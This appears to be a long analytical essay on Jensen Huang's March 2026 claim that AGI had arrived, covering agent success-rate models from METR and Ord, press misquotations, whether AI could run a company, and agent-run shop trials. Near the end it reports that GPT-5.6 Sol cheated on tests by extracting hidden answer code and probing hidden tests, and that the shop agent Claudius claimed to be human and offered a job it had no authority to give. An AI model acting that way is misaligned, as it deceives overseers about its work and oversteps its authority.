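This is a good reason to credit an AI that succeeds, and a good reply to anyone who would insist that the company last. It is weaker support for the claim that AI had already succeeded by March 2026. People can say that humans build billion-dollar companies because there are many examples, but Huang offered none by an AI. Human founders also had to do a great deal before luck could help them. Borders raised more than $120 million before Webvan sold its first groceries, and its managers then had to hire people, sign contracts and open warehouses.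 An agent that had done the same and then had a lucky day on the stock market would have a strong claim to have passed Fridman's test, but Huang's agent writes an app and then depends mostly on luck.

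## The zero percent chance of agents building Nvidia

An agent's app might reach a value of $1 billion largely by luck, but Huang put the odds of agents building a company like Nvidia at "zero percent". He did not tell Fridman why, but earlier in the interview he had talked at length about how Nvidia became what it is, and those answers show what the agents would have to do.

### What Huang ruled out

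Huang used "those agents" to mean agents like the ones he had just described, which people in China were sending out to find work. They ran on OpenClaw with the language models available in March 2026. He did not mention later models or give a date after which the odds might change. He was also talking about building Nvidia, which is a separate question from whether AI could do his own job of running it. To build it, the agents would have to start without its products, customers and 43,000 employees.

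It is unclear whether Huang meant 100,000 agents making separate attempts or working as a single team. He may have meant separate attempts, since he and Fridman had been talking about individuals who each launch an agent. In that case, each agent's chance of success would have to be below about one in 20 million for the chance of even one success to round down to zero percent. If he meant a single team, it would be more than twice the size of Nvidia's workforce, so he evidently did not think the agents would fail because there were too few of them.

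Kahn took Huang to mean that OpenClaw agents "could never replicate Nvidia". This is a fair paraphrase for the agents of March 2026, because an agent with no chance of success will fail however long it tries. But Huang did not say "never", and he made no prediction about OpenClaw agents running on later models, which users can switch to as they come out. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'* understates his claim. According to its summary, Huang doubted that "multiple AI agents" could build a company like Nvidia, whereas he gave 100,000 of them no chance.

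### What building Nvidia took

Nvidia's first chips were specialised for graphics. Huang told Fridman that the market for such chips was too small to fund much research, so he wanted them to handle general computing too. Nvidia's engineers made the chips programmable, then added a standard format for decimal numbers. Researchers noticed that they could move their software from ordinary processors to graphics chips. This work eventually led to CUDA, the platform that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for all kinds of calculation.

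CUDA also needed users. Developers want to reach many people, so they write software for platforms that are already widely used. Huang considers a large user base more important than good design. His example was x86, the processor design that became the standard despite heavy criticism, while more elegant rivals largely failed. CUDA had rivals as well, but Nvidia was already selling millions of GeForce gaming chips a year. Huang decided to put CUDA on every one of them, whether or not the buyer had a use for it.

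Adding CUDA raised the cost of the chips by 50%, and gamers would not pay extra for something they didn't want. Nvidia's gross margin was 35% at the time, so for every $100 of sales it spent $65 on making the product, leaving $35 for everything else. A 50% rise would take the $65 to $97.50 and leave $2.50. Huang's statement that CUDA consumed all of Nvidia's gross profit is therefore only a slight exaggeration.

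Huang recalled that Nvidia's market value fell from somewhere between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion, which is still more than Fridman's definition requires a company to be worth. He blamed CUDA, though the 2008 financial crisis, which he did not mention, also came soon after its launch. Nvidia kept CUDA on its gaming chips anyway. Its staff wrote books and taught university classes, and researchers who played games discovered that they already owned a chip that could run CUDA. Huang said it took Nvidia a decade to be able to afford the decision.

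He also had to convince other companies. About three years before the interview, he told the heads of several memory manufacturers that a type of memory then used mainly in supercomputers would become standard in data centres. It "sounded ridiculous" at first, he said, but several of them invested. He still visits suppliers to explain what he expects to happen, draws pictures, answers questions and asks each to invest several billion dollars. He thinks they agree because they trust him. He said Nvidia has bought from the chip manufacturer TSMC for three decades without a contract.

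The suppliers' work has become harder too. Nvidia's newest racks, with 1.3 million or more parts from some 200 suppliers, are too dense to assemble inside a data centre, so the suppliers now assemble each two- or three-ton rack and ship it whole. They also need enough electricity to run and test the machines before shipping them.

Agents could most plausibly take over the thinking in this account, such as designing the chips or working out that CUDA needed many users. Persuading people would be harder. An agent can write a good argument for a new kind of memory, but the manufacturers were also relying on Huang's record, and even 100,000 new agents would have no record. Huang had none either when he co-founded Nvidia, so this obstacle need not be permanent, but he took many years to build one.

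Agents would also need an owner or investors willing to accept years of very low profits. Nvidia could survive the cost of CUDA because it had a gaming business and shareholders who did not force it to stop. Adoption would be hard to speed up. Even a team that wrote CUDA in a week would have had to wait for students to learn it, researchers to build software on it, and other developers to decide it was worth using.

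### Why more agents may not help

Near the start of the interview, Huang explained a limit that engineers call Amdahl's law. If computation makes up half of a job, he said, speeding it up a million times makes the whole job only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The same limit applies to agents. If *N* agents can share a fraction *f* of the work, and the rest has to happen in order, they finish faster by a factor of

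1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

A group of 100,000 agents would finish a project about 2 times as fast as one agent if they can share half of the work, about 10 times as fast if they can share 90%, and about 100 times as fast if they can share 99%. Much of CUDA's development had to happen in order. Nvidia had to get the chips into people's computers before students could learn to program them, and the students had to learn before they could write anything useful.

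Amdahl's law concerns speed, but a long chain of steps is also less reliable than a short one. The research organisation METR tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, going by how long a skilled person needs for each. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to extend this to other lengths. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that the task contains, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. With *T* for the length of the task and *H* for the 50% time horizon,

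chance of success = 0.5^(*T*/*H*)

An agent therefore succeeds at half of the tasks of length *H*, a quarter of those twice as long, and an eighth of those three times as long. This pattern would result if a task consisted of many small steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Under the model, a task can be only about one seventieth as long for 99% success as for 50%.

METR has had trouble measuring the best models. Since 8 May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, describes those capabilities as "getting harder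 to measure". Sixteen hours is therefore a reasonable example value of *H*, but the best models of December 2026 may well exceed it.

A task that would occupy a skilled person for a month, or 160 working hours, is ten times the 16-hour horizon, so an agent's chance of success is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. If 100,000 agents tried separately and their failures were unrelated, about 98 would succeed. Longer tasks soon cancel this advantage, because each doubling of the number of agents adds only 16 hours to the length of task at which the group has an even chance of at least one success. With 100,000 agents, that length is about 274 hours, or seven working weeks, whereas CUDA took a decade.

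### Errors, checks and shared work

Ord had given up the constant failure rate by the time Huang spoke. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February 2026, the failure rate falls as a task proceeds, so agents do better on very long tasks than the first model predicts and worse on very short ones. A newer analysis of METR's results had changed Ord's mind. It used a formula with one more number, *k*:

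chance of success = 0.5^((*T*/*H*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the original model, and if *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Ord gives *k* values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table compares the two models for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Length of task in working time | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Week (40 hours) | 18% | 30% |
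| Month (160 hours) | 1 in 1,024 | 6% |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 1 in 4 × 10^37 | 1 in 285,000 |
| Decade (20,000 hours) | 1 in 2 × 10^376 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

The odds depend heavily on the choice of model. On a year-long task, 100,000 independent agents have practically no chance of a single success under the first model and about a 30% chance under the second. A decade-long task looks hopeless under both, but with the human value of *k* its odds would be about 1 in 16,000. None of these figures is a forecast, because METR has no tasks anywhere near a year long. They show that the available measurements can reveal little about a project on the scale of Nvidia.

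There is also disagreement about whether the failure rate really falls. Some tasks are easier than others of the same length, and the long tasks that agents complete tend to be the easy ones. This can make the rate seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by looking at repeated runs. If the rate is constant within each task, an agent should on average be just as likely to succeed twice in two runs of a one-hour task as once in one run of a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of work.

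In METR's original data, five leading models succeeded twice as often as this rule predicts, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. Zhao accepts another explanation, that human working time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an AI. In METR's newer data, whether the failure rate appears to rise depends on how METR obtained the human times. If it does rise, long chains of work are even harder for agents than Ord first thought.

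All these formulas describe an agent working alone. A well-organised team can do much better by catching mistakes before they spread. Suppose a manager divides the year-long task into 125 steps of 16 hours each, has ten agents attempt every step, and can always tell which attempts succeeded. All ten fail at a given step only about 0.1% of the time, so the team has about an 88.5% chance of completing all 125 steps, using 1,250 attempts. Without the checks, even 100,000 agents would have almost no chance of finishing the task under the constant-rate model.

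The example depends on attempts being independent and on someone being able to check them. Independence is doubtful. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Running ten more copies of GPT-5 on a task it always fails would achieve nothing.

A programmer can often test software within minutes, but some kinds of work are nearly impossible to check. Nobody could quickly test whether putting CUDA on gaming chips was a good idea. Investors seemed to think it was a mistake, and Nvidia needed a decade to prove otherwise. Nor could Huang have tried ten different strategies and kept the best one, because each would have used up the same profits and suppliers' patience.

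Dividing the work also helps only where the parts are independent. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could each solve one in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what came before can understand. Building Nvidia involved a great deal of both independent and sequential work. Its 43,000 employees can design, test and sell at the same time because earlier decisions gave them something to work on.

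### Huang's agentic scaling law

Huang was far more optimistic about large numbers of agents in the first half-hour of the interview. He listed four "scaling laws", each a way to get better results from AI by using more computing power. Developers can train a model on more data, refine it after training, or let it think for longer before it answers. The fourth, the "agentic scaling law", is to let one agent start many others, which he called "multiplying AI". When describing it, he compared adding agents to hiring employees.

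The comparison between agents and employees is loose. If agents were just like employees, the zero percent caveat would be hard to explain, because 100,000 of them would give a new company more than twice Nvidia's staff. In AI research, a scaling law is normally an equation, fitted to measurements, that relates computing power or data to performance. Huang gave no equation or measurements for agents, so his law cannot be used to predict what 100,000 of them could do. He also knew that adding workers has drawbacks. He told Fridman that when engineers spread a computing job over many machines, "everything gets in the way", including the network that connects them.

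The law suggests the odds could change. Huang described a loop in which agents produce new data and experience, developers use the best of it to train the next models, and those models make better agents. If the loop works, what was true of "those agents" in March 2026 will become less relevant over time. In 2025, Ord cited METR's finding that time horizons were doubling every seven months. At that pace, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 20,000 hours, a working decade, in about six years. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but it shows why the missing date matters.

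The caveat, like the law, served Huang's commercial interests, because investors would be glad to hear that no number of agents could build a competitor to Nvidia. Both remarks may still be right, but he gave no figures to support either.

### Teams of agents since March 2026

Since the interview, agents have become able to do some of a team's management work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review on a site for AI engineers, describes the model directing other agents, including ones that run on different models, evaluating their work, and staying coherent through very long projects. The reviewers had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process, on practical engineering work, but they did not run a controlled test. A model that can direct and check others has two of the abilities that a long project requires.

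The agents' labour would also be a small part of the cost of building another Nvidia. Latent.Space puts the cost below $6 an hour per agent, so 100,000 agents working 2,000 hours each would cost less than $1.2 billion a year. Huang said he asks a single supplier to invest more than that.

A manager also needs honest results from its agents, and some models cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software, though METR believes that a test's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In a company, an agent might similarly report sales it has not made, and every later decision based on those sales would be wrong.

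None of these teams tried to build a company, which is harder than running the small shops and firms that people have given to agents. They show that large numbers of agents can be very useful when the work divides easily and someone can verify the result. Huang's zero percent caveat was about building Nvidia, where neither condition reliably holds.

### Whether Huang walked back his claim

Journalists disagreed about how Huang's caveats affected his claim. In The Verge, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* (Field, 2026) carried the subheading "He then seemed to slightly walk back the claim." TechSpot (2026) went further, describing Huang as "quickly softening the claim" and conceding that AI "may not yet match human capability." Huang made no such concession in the exchange, where he compared the agents with Nvidia, not with people.

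Benzinga treated the short-lived company as part of the standard Huang was applying, not as a retreat. The zero percent caveat was not a retreat either, because Huang had never claimed that agents could build Nvidia. Fridman had asked about a company worth more than $1 billion, and Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, over 4,000 times as much. Someone can consistently believe that an agent could build a billion-dollar company and that no number of agents could build Nvidia.

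Huang had softened his claim earlier, when he moved from "achieved" to "possible" in answer to Fridman's next question. The Verge's cautious wording fits that change well. The Nvidia remark is not further proof of a retreat, at least under the definition Fridman had given him.

The caveat is poor evidence that AGI had not arrived, even in the term's usual, broader sense. People who use that sense have more reason to read it as a retreat, since humans built Nvidia and it would seem strange to give 100,000 agents no chance of doing so if they matched people across most kinds of thinking. But 100,000 people picked at random would almost certainly fail too, because success would also take capital, suppliers' trust and a great deal of luck.

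## Whether Huang said AI could not replace him as chief executive

Huang did not tell Fridman that AI could not replace him as chief executive. He does not say it anywhere in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, which covers almost two and a half hours of conversation, including long passages on how he runs Nvidia and closing chapters on jobs, consciousness and death. When Fridman asked whether an AI system could run a company, he answered "Possible". Several news outlets nevertheless reported that he had conceded something close to the claim that AI could not replace him. He also made remarks about jobs and intelligence that could support a case against an AI chief executive, though he never combined them into such a case and some are hard to reconcile with his claim about AGI.

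### How news outlets paraphrased him

According to the subheading of The Hans India's *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived*, Huang "warns true human-level enterprise intelligence remains distant." Huang did not use the phrase "enterprise intelligence", and the only quotation the newspaper offers in support is his remark about 100,000 agents and Nvidia. He gave no date in that remark, so "distant" is the newspaper's addition. He was also talking only about Nvidia, which is exceptionally difficult to build. An agent that could run a profitable hotel chain would have considerable enterprise intelligence but might still have no chance of building Nvidia.

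Tom's Guide came closer to reporting that Huang said AI could not replace him as chief executive, but it contradicted itself. Its article opens with AI that "could even do his job" and take charge of a company worth trillions of dollars. Further down, it says Huang "acknowledged that today's AI agents aren't capable of running a company like Nvidia", which would mean that AI couldn't do his job. But the quotation that follows shows that Huang was talking about "building" such a company. Tom's Guide also wrote that he stopped short of claiming AI could fully replace human decision-making. That is true, but Fridman hadn't asked him about it. The article also rewrites his sentence about a digital influencer inside quotation marks and calls him James in its subheading, so it isn't a reliable guide to his exact words.

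IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Claims 'We've Achieved AGI'* says Huang acknowledged that "building and sustaining" a company like Nvidia is far beyond current AI, but he said nothing about sustaining one. The article's later remark that AI chief executives are not taking over boardrooms is the newspaper's own conclusion.

TechSpot, which wrongly reported a concession about human capability, also credited the definition to Fridman and then called it "Huang's definition" in the next paragraph. In another interview that week, Huang urged engineers to use far more AI, and TechSpot saw a conflict between that advice and the AGI claim. It reasonably inferred from the advice that AI still needed a lot of human guidance, though Huang did not draw that inference himself.

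Fortune made the opposite mistake and overstated Huang's certainty. A photo caption in Kahn's article puts "AGI has already been achieved" in quotation marks, though Huang's sentence began with "I think".

The opening of the Tom's Guide article has some basis, but Huang probably didn't mean that AI could already replace him. A reader could conclude that he did because Fridman began his definition with an AI "able to essentially do your job", and Huang said of the finished definition, "I think it's now". Huang also never objected to the original wording. But Fridman dropped that wording almost at once, and Huang defended his answer with the example of a short-lived app, which has little in common with running Nvidia.

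### "Absolutely not" in Mumbai

The claim that Huang said AI could not replace him as chief executive may have begun with a 2024 headline. On 24 October that year, Huang spoke at an Nvidia conference in Mumbai. Kanetkar reported in Business Insider that when someone asked if AI would take "his job", he replied, "Absolutely not" (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will do parts of some jobs*). A day later, Berger (2024) repeated the exchange in Fortune, in *Nvidia’s billionaire CEO says AI can do a lot of things*. The headline ends with "except take his job", and Berger joked that the AI armageddon would pass over Nvidia's chief executive.

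Other reports of the event suggest that the question wasn't about Huang. According to Dhiren's *Akshay Kumar asks Nvidia CEO what ‘AI cannot copy’* (2024), Huang was on stage with the Bollywood actor Akshay Kumar, who had asked what AI could not copy from humans. Storyboard18's *India will be an intelligence market* (2024) quotes the disputed question as "is AI going to take your job?" In the answer it quotes, Huang says that somebody who uses AI to automate 20% to 50% of the work "is going to take your job." There, "your job" has to mean the listener's, so it probably meant the same in the question. A reporter who thought the question was addressed to Huang would naturally have changed "your job" to "his job".

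Gulf News' *Is AI going to take your job?* (2024) also presents the line as reassurance for the audience. A Press Trust of India report in Rediff's *Nvidia CEO Charms India* (2024) describes Huang calming Kumar's worries about jobs in general.

In Mumbai in October 2024, Huang said AI could do 20% of some people's work and 50% of other people's a thousand times better, but "in no job can they do all of it." This implied that AI could not fully replace a chief executive. However, he introduced the point with "As we speak", so he was describing AI at that time, and he did not repeat it to Fridman in March 2026.

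### A job's purpose and its tasks

Immediately after the Nvidia remark, Huang told Fridman that people are worried about their jobs and should remember that the purpose of a job and the tasks and tools involved in it are "related, not the same." His first example was himself. He had been a chief executive for 34 years, by his count longer than anyone else in technology, and his tools had changed continually, sometimes within two or three years. Burleigh (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s advice to workers scared of AI*, recast this as a statement that technology had not managed to "snatch his job". That is a fair account of the past, but Huang made no prediction about his own job.

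About ten minutes later, Huang said that AI would eliminate many tasks and that people whose "job is the task" were very likely to face disruption. He said everyone else should learn to automate the tasks within their job, and that he would always choose a graduate who was expert in AI over one who had never used it.

Huang has repeated the idea many times since. In July 2026, he told an audience at Y Combinator's Startup School that "many tasks will be automated away" and that every job would change (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August, he said that people who warn of disaster theorise about science fiction because it "makes them sound smart", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*.

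The distinction is useful because forecasters often assume that if AI can do a task, the occupation will disappear. But it offers individual workers less comfort than Huang suggests. In an interview published in April, he said it was unlikely that most people would lose a job to AI, but likely that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI." Workers replaced by a colleague who uses AI are still out of work, and if that colleague can do the work of three people, two of the three jobs may disappear. Fortune (2026) contrasted his view with that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that AI will wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

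### Radiologists

Huang's main evidence was radiology, the medical specialty that interprets scans. He said AI researchers had predicted that radiologists would be the first to be replaced, because computers would become better than people at recognising images. By his account, computers did so around 2019 or 2020, and AI now drives "every radiology platform", yet the number of radiologists grew. He argued that a radiologist's purpose is to help diagnose disease, and that reading scans faster lets hospitals see more patients and earn more money, so they need more radiologists.

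He named no country and gave no figures for the growth, and Burleigh repeated the story without adding any. If he is right about the growth, the explanation still depends on how much faster the work becomes and how many more patients arrive. Let *s* be the share of a radiologist's time that goes on reading scans, and suppose AI makes the reading *k* times as fast. The time needed for each patient falls from 1 to

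(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

To keep the same number of radiologists busy, the number of patients has to rise by a factor of 1 divided by that amount, which is Amdahl's law again. The table below uses invented values of *s* and *k* to show how much patient numbers must grow just to prevent job losses.

| Share of time spent reading scans | AI doubles reading speed | AI makes reading ten times as fast | AI does all the reading |
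|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 257% | 400% |
| 100% | 100% | 900% | No growth is enough |

Huang's story is plausible toward the top left of the table, since a hospital with a long waiting list could easily find a third more patients to scan. It is much harder to believe toward the bottom right. The last cell matches the exception he made for workers whose job consists only of the task.

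His account leaves it unclear where radiologists belong in the table. He said the forecasters were "absolutely right" that AI would take over the studying of scans, which belongs in the right-hand column. A few sentences later, he said "we're able to study scans so much faster now", which sounds like people reading scans with help and belongs further left. Only the second description fits well with his explanation. If that description is correct, the example shows what happens when AI speeds up part of a job, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

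The growth could have other causes. An ageing population needs more scans whether or not AI helps to read them. Radiologists also train for years, so the number at work in 2026 partly reflects career choices people made before they knew how good the software would be. Comparing hospitals that adopted AI early with similar hospitals that did not would help to separate these causes.

Huang also blamed the forecasters for a worldwide shortage of radiologists, saying they had frightened people away from the profession and that the warnings "did harm." Ma (2026) reports that Huang broadened this argument a few weeks later, saying that predictions of an AI apocalypse would backfire and placing some of the blame on overconfident chief executives. Huang gave no evidence that fewer people had applied to train as radiologists. Rapid growth in demand would also produce a shortage, and he had just said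 that demand was growing.

### Software engineers

Huang applied the same reasoning to his own company. He said the number of software engineers at Nvidia would "grow, not decline" because he employs them to solve problems and doesn't care how many lines of code they write.

Nvidia's total workforce grew 42%, from 29,600 at the end of the 2024 financial year to 42,000 by March 2026, according to Business Chief's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang*. These figures include all employees, so the number of software engineers may have grown faster or slower. Nvidia's late-August results also showed quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% in a year (Fortune, 2026). A company whose sales double in a year can hire thousands of people even if each of them gets much more done. Few employers are growing that fast, so Nvidia is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere.

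Huang expects the gains in output to be very large. *‘Are you insane?’* (Smith, 2025) reported that he had criticised managers at Nvidia for telling their staff to use less AI. Days before the Fridman interview came out, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of AI tokens. According to TechSpot, he wanted the tokens to make engineers ten times as productive. If they did, Nvidia would need more engineers only if it had more than ten times as much engineering work. Huang may well believe there is that much to do, but this is a prediction about demand and doesn't follow from the difference between purpose and task.

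He was even more optimistic about programmers worldwide, whose number he thought had just gone from 30 million to perhaps 1 billion. He reached that figure by redefining coding as specifying what a computer should build, so a carpenter who describes a design to an AI counts as a coder. This may be a good description of where programming is going, but it doesn't mean the original 30 million will keep getting paid.

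### Sixty superhuman colleagues

Fridman later asked whether there was anything in human consciousness that a chip could never replicate. Huang replied (2:11:18), "I don't know if the chip will ever get nervous." He thought AI would learn to recognise and understand emotions but did not think his chips would feel them. He said two people in identical circumstances can perform very differently because of what they feel, while two computers might give different results only for statistical reasons.

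He then distinguished intelligence from humanity and called intelligence "a commodity", again using his own job as evidence. About 60 people report directly to him, and all of them are better educated than he is and know their fields better than he does. "They're all superhuman to me," he said, yet he sits in the middle "orchestrating" them. He asked what allowed him, a former dishwasher, to do that, and answered that character, determination, compassion and tolerance for pain are different from intelligence and that people should value them more.

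Calling intelligence a "commodity" doesn't fit well with what Huang had said 45 minutes earlier, when he compared AI tokens to iPhones, with free, mid-priced and premium versions, and predicted that customers would soon pay $1,000 per million for the most intelligent tokens. If buyers will pay that much for better intelligence, it is still scarce. He seems to have meant that intelligence was becoming something people could buy, which is a weaker claim and also describes Nvidia's business.

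Huang offered all this to reassure listeners, and did not conclude that an AI could not be chief executive. But his remarks suggest an argument for that conclusion:

1. AI automates tasks, and a chief executive's job is more than its tasks.
2. The purpose of the job is to get experts to produce something together, and the person who does this need not be the most intelligent.
3. It depends instead on character, determination and tolerance for pain.
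4. Machines don't feel anything, so they cannot have these qualities.

### Testing the argument

Huang's account of his working day suggests that intelligence is important to his job. He told Fridman that he reasons through problems in front of his staff so that they can challenge individual steps. "Every single meeting is a reasoning meeting," he said. He defines intelligence as including reasoning and planning. He may know less than each of his 60 colleagues about that colleague's field, but he spends much of his time doing what he says AI is turning into a commodity.

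AI might also have an advantage over Huang in breadth of expertise. He needs so many direct reports because no one person is an expert in memory, optics, processors, networking, power and cooling. He avoids one-to-one meetings and puts each problem to the whole group, so that a specialist in power can object to a cooling design. An AI with expert knowledge of every field could notice many of these conflicts by itself. It would still need people or other agents to do the work, but it could coordinate them with a better understanding of what each was doing.

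Feelings are a weak point in the argument. Huang told Fridman that he hits psychological low points "all the time." He copes by breaking a problem into parts, telling someone who can do something about it, and then forgetting it. He compared this last habit to the "systematic forgetting" that AI systems need when they learn. All three habits stop anxiety from interfering with decisions. A system that felt no anxiety would not need them, so it is unclear why lacking anxiety would be a disadvantage.

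A better reason to think that character matters is that other people respond to it. Employees may work harder for someone who shares the risk with them, and suppliers may invest billions because they believe a particular person. An AI that made identical decisions might not get the same cooperation. But people can also trust something other than a person. Huang said that software developers choose CUDA because they trust Nvidia to maintain it, and that he trusts TSMC because it has delivered on its promises for decades. An AI manager with a similar record could presumably earn some trust too.

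### Who sets the goals

Huang said that evaluating results, looking for new problems to solve, and innovation will remain part of a software engineer's job. "None of that stuff is gonna go away," he said. This could mean that the work will always exist or that people will always do it. His examples support only the first reading. Patients will always need diagnoses, but a person may not always provide them, just as people still use lifts although hardly anyone now works as a lift operator.

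His answer on AGI makes the stronger meaning difficult to defend. Fridman's definition required an AI that could innovate, find customers, manage, and build a team, and Huang said that it existed now. If agents can do those things, people are no longer the only ones who can innovate and manage, and if they can't, AI had not met Fridman's definition. Huang can resolve the conflict only by saying that agents innovate and manage just well enough for a simple app, which fits his example but makes his claim about AGI much weaker.

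In a May 2026 conversation transcribed by the Milken Institute (2026), Huang described the division of labour between people and computers more precisely. The user supplies the intention by telling the computer what they want, and the computer "understands your intention", works out a plan and picks its tools. Huang leads Nvidia in a similar way. He told Fridman that he deliberately under-specifies his strategies so that 43,000 employees can improve on them. With capable agents, he could specify even less, and eventually the chief executive would contribute little beyond wanting the company to do well.

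Agents may also start directing people. Huang told Fridman that agents would constantly text their users to report that a job was finished and ask what to do next, which leaves the user in charge. Within a month, he was predicting that agents would "harass" and "micromanage" workers (Burleigh, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever*). He meant this as evidence that people would stay busy, but an agent that micromanages an employee by deciding what they should work on next has taken over a small part of a manager's job.

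A chief executive's purpose comes from the shareholders, who own the company, and the board, which appoints the chief executive on their behalf. Huang, for example, had to explain to Nvidia's board why it should accept years of poor profits for CUDA. A chief executive seems safer than other employees because nobody in the company ranks above the position and could hand its work to a machine, but a board could in principle give an AI the same purpose if it believed the AI would produce better results. The AI would not need ambitions of its own. The board's main worries would be whether it could judge the AI's decisions before it was too late, and whom to hold responsible for a disastrous one. Those are strong reasons to keep a person in charge, but they concern oversight rather than Huang's distinction between purpose and task.

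### Replacing Huang in practice

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia's board made the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive while it looked for a permanent successor, as Lin (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is out at Nvidia*. Nvidia reinstated him later that month. On 24 November, he told employees that the company did not need ordinary succession planning because it already had several capable leaders running different parts of it, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Tuesday Jensen Huang Said Nvidia Doesn't Need a Succession Plan* (2026).

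He had given Fridman a similar answer in March. He said he did not believe in succession planning because the best preparation was to pass on knowledge every day. He also said he hoped to die on the job. His answer implies that other people can learn much of what he does from him. An AI could learn from the same material if someone recorded it. Near the end of the interview, Huang imagined such an AI, made from his inbox and "everything I've said", which he would send at the speed of light to join a humanoid robot on a spaceship.

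The idea was playful, and Huang had suggested something similar before. When he was 60, he told CNBC that he might run Nvidia for another three or four decades, partly as a robot, which Vice presumed was a joke. With Fridman, he talked about putting the AI copy on the spaceship but did not mention letting it run the company.

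## How well AI agents have run businesses

Huang cited no trial of an agent running a business, though Anthropic had published the results of one three months before the interview came out. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, has since put agents in charge of a shop and a café. An agent can evidently open a small business and hire people, but making money has been much harder, and none of these businesses has been worth anywhere near $1 billion.

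### Anthropic's office shop

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, named Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

A second phase used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (18 December 2025) reports that Claudius also received a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either to a customer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the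 business expanded to New York and London.

The sums were small. According to one internal message, revenue was $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000. A business that met that target every quarter would need more than 16,000 years to take in $1 billion. The message also contained a subtraction error, giving the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

Its author was Seymour Cash, a second agent that Anthropic had added as chief executive to make Claudius more disciplined. After Seymour was added, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour. Seymour was a poor check on Claudius because both agents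 ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law bans. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge against thieves, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, though the vote was about what to call Seymour. Anthropic later handed the system to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many of the failures happened because training the models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

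People stacked the shelves, delivered the goods and rescued the agents from bad deals. Claudius also had to check with a person before buying anything. It is hard to tell why profits improved, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and its staff were getting tired of pressing for discounts, which would also have raised profits.

### Andon Labs' shop and café

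Andon Labs opened both businesses in April 2026, a few weeks after the interview came out. Fortune (2026) reports that the premise was to have no human decision-makers. People would do only the physical work, with protections that Andon Labs had arranged.

The founders signed a three-year lease for the San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, it also had trouble with employees' schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. When revenue had reached only $2,000, one founder, Axel Backlund, said Luna could handle buying, pricing and staffing individually, but that "a strategic element"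 might be missing, according to the Retail Owners Institute.

The founders were right to be doubtful. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna used. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers, despite the good location. The stock included board games, soap dispensers and paperbacks. The reporter had to ask Luna by telephone for a can of Olipop, and Luna replied that it did not sell lollipops.

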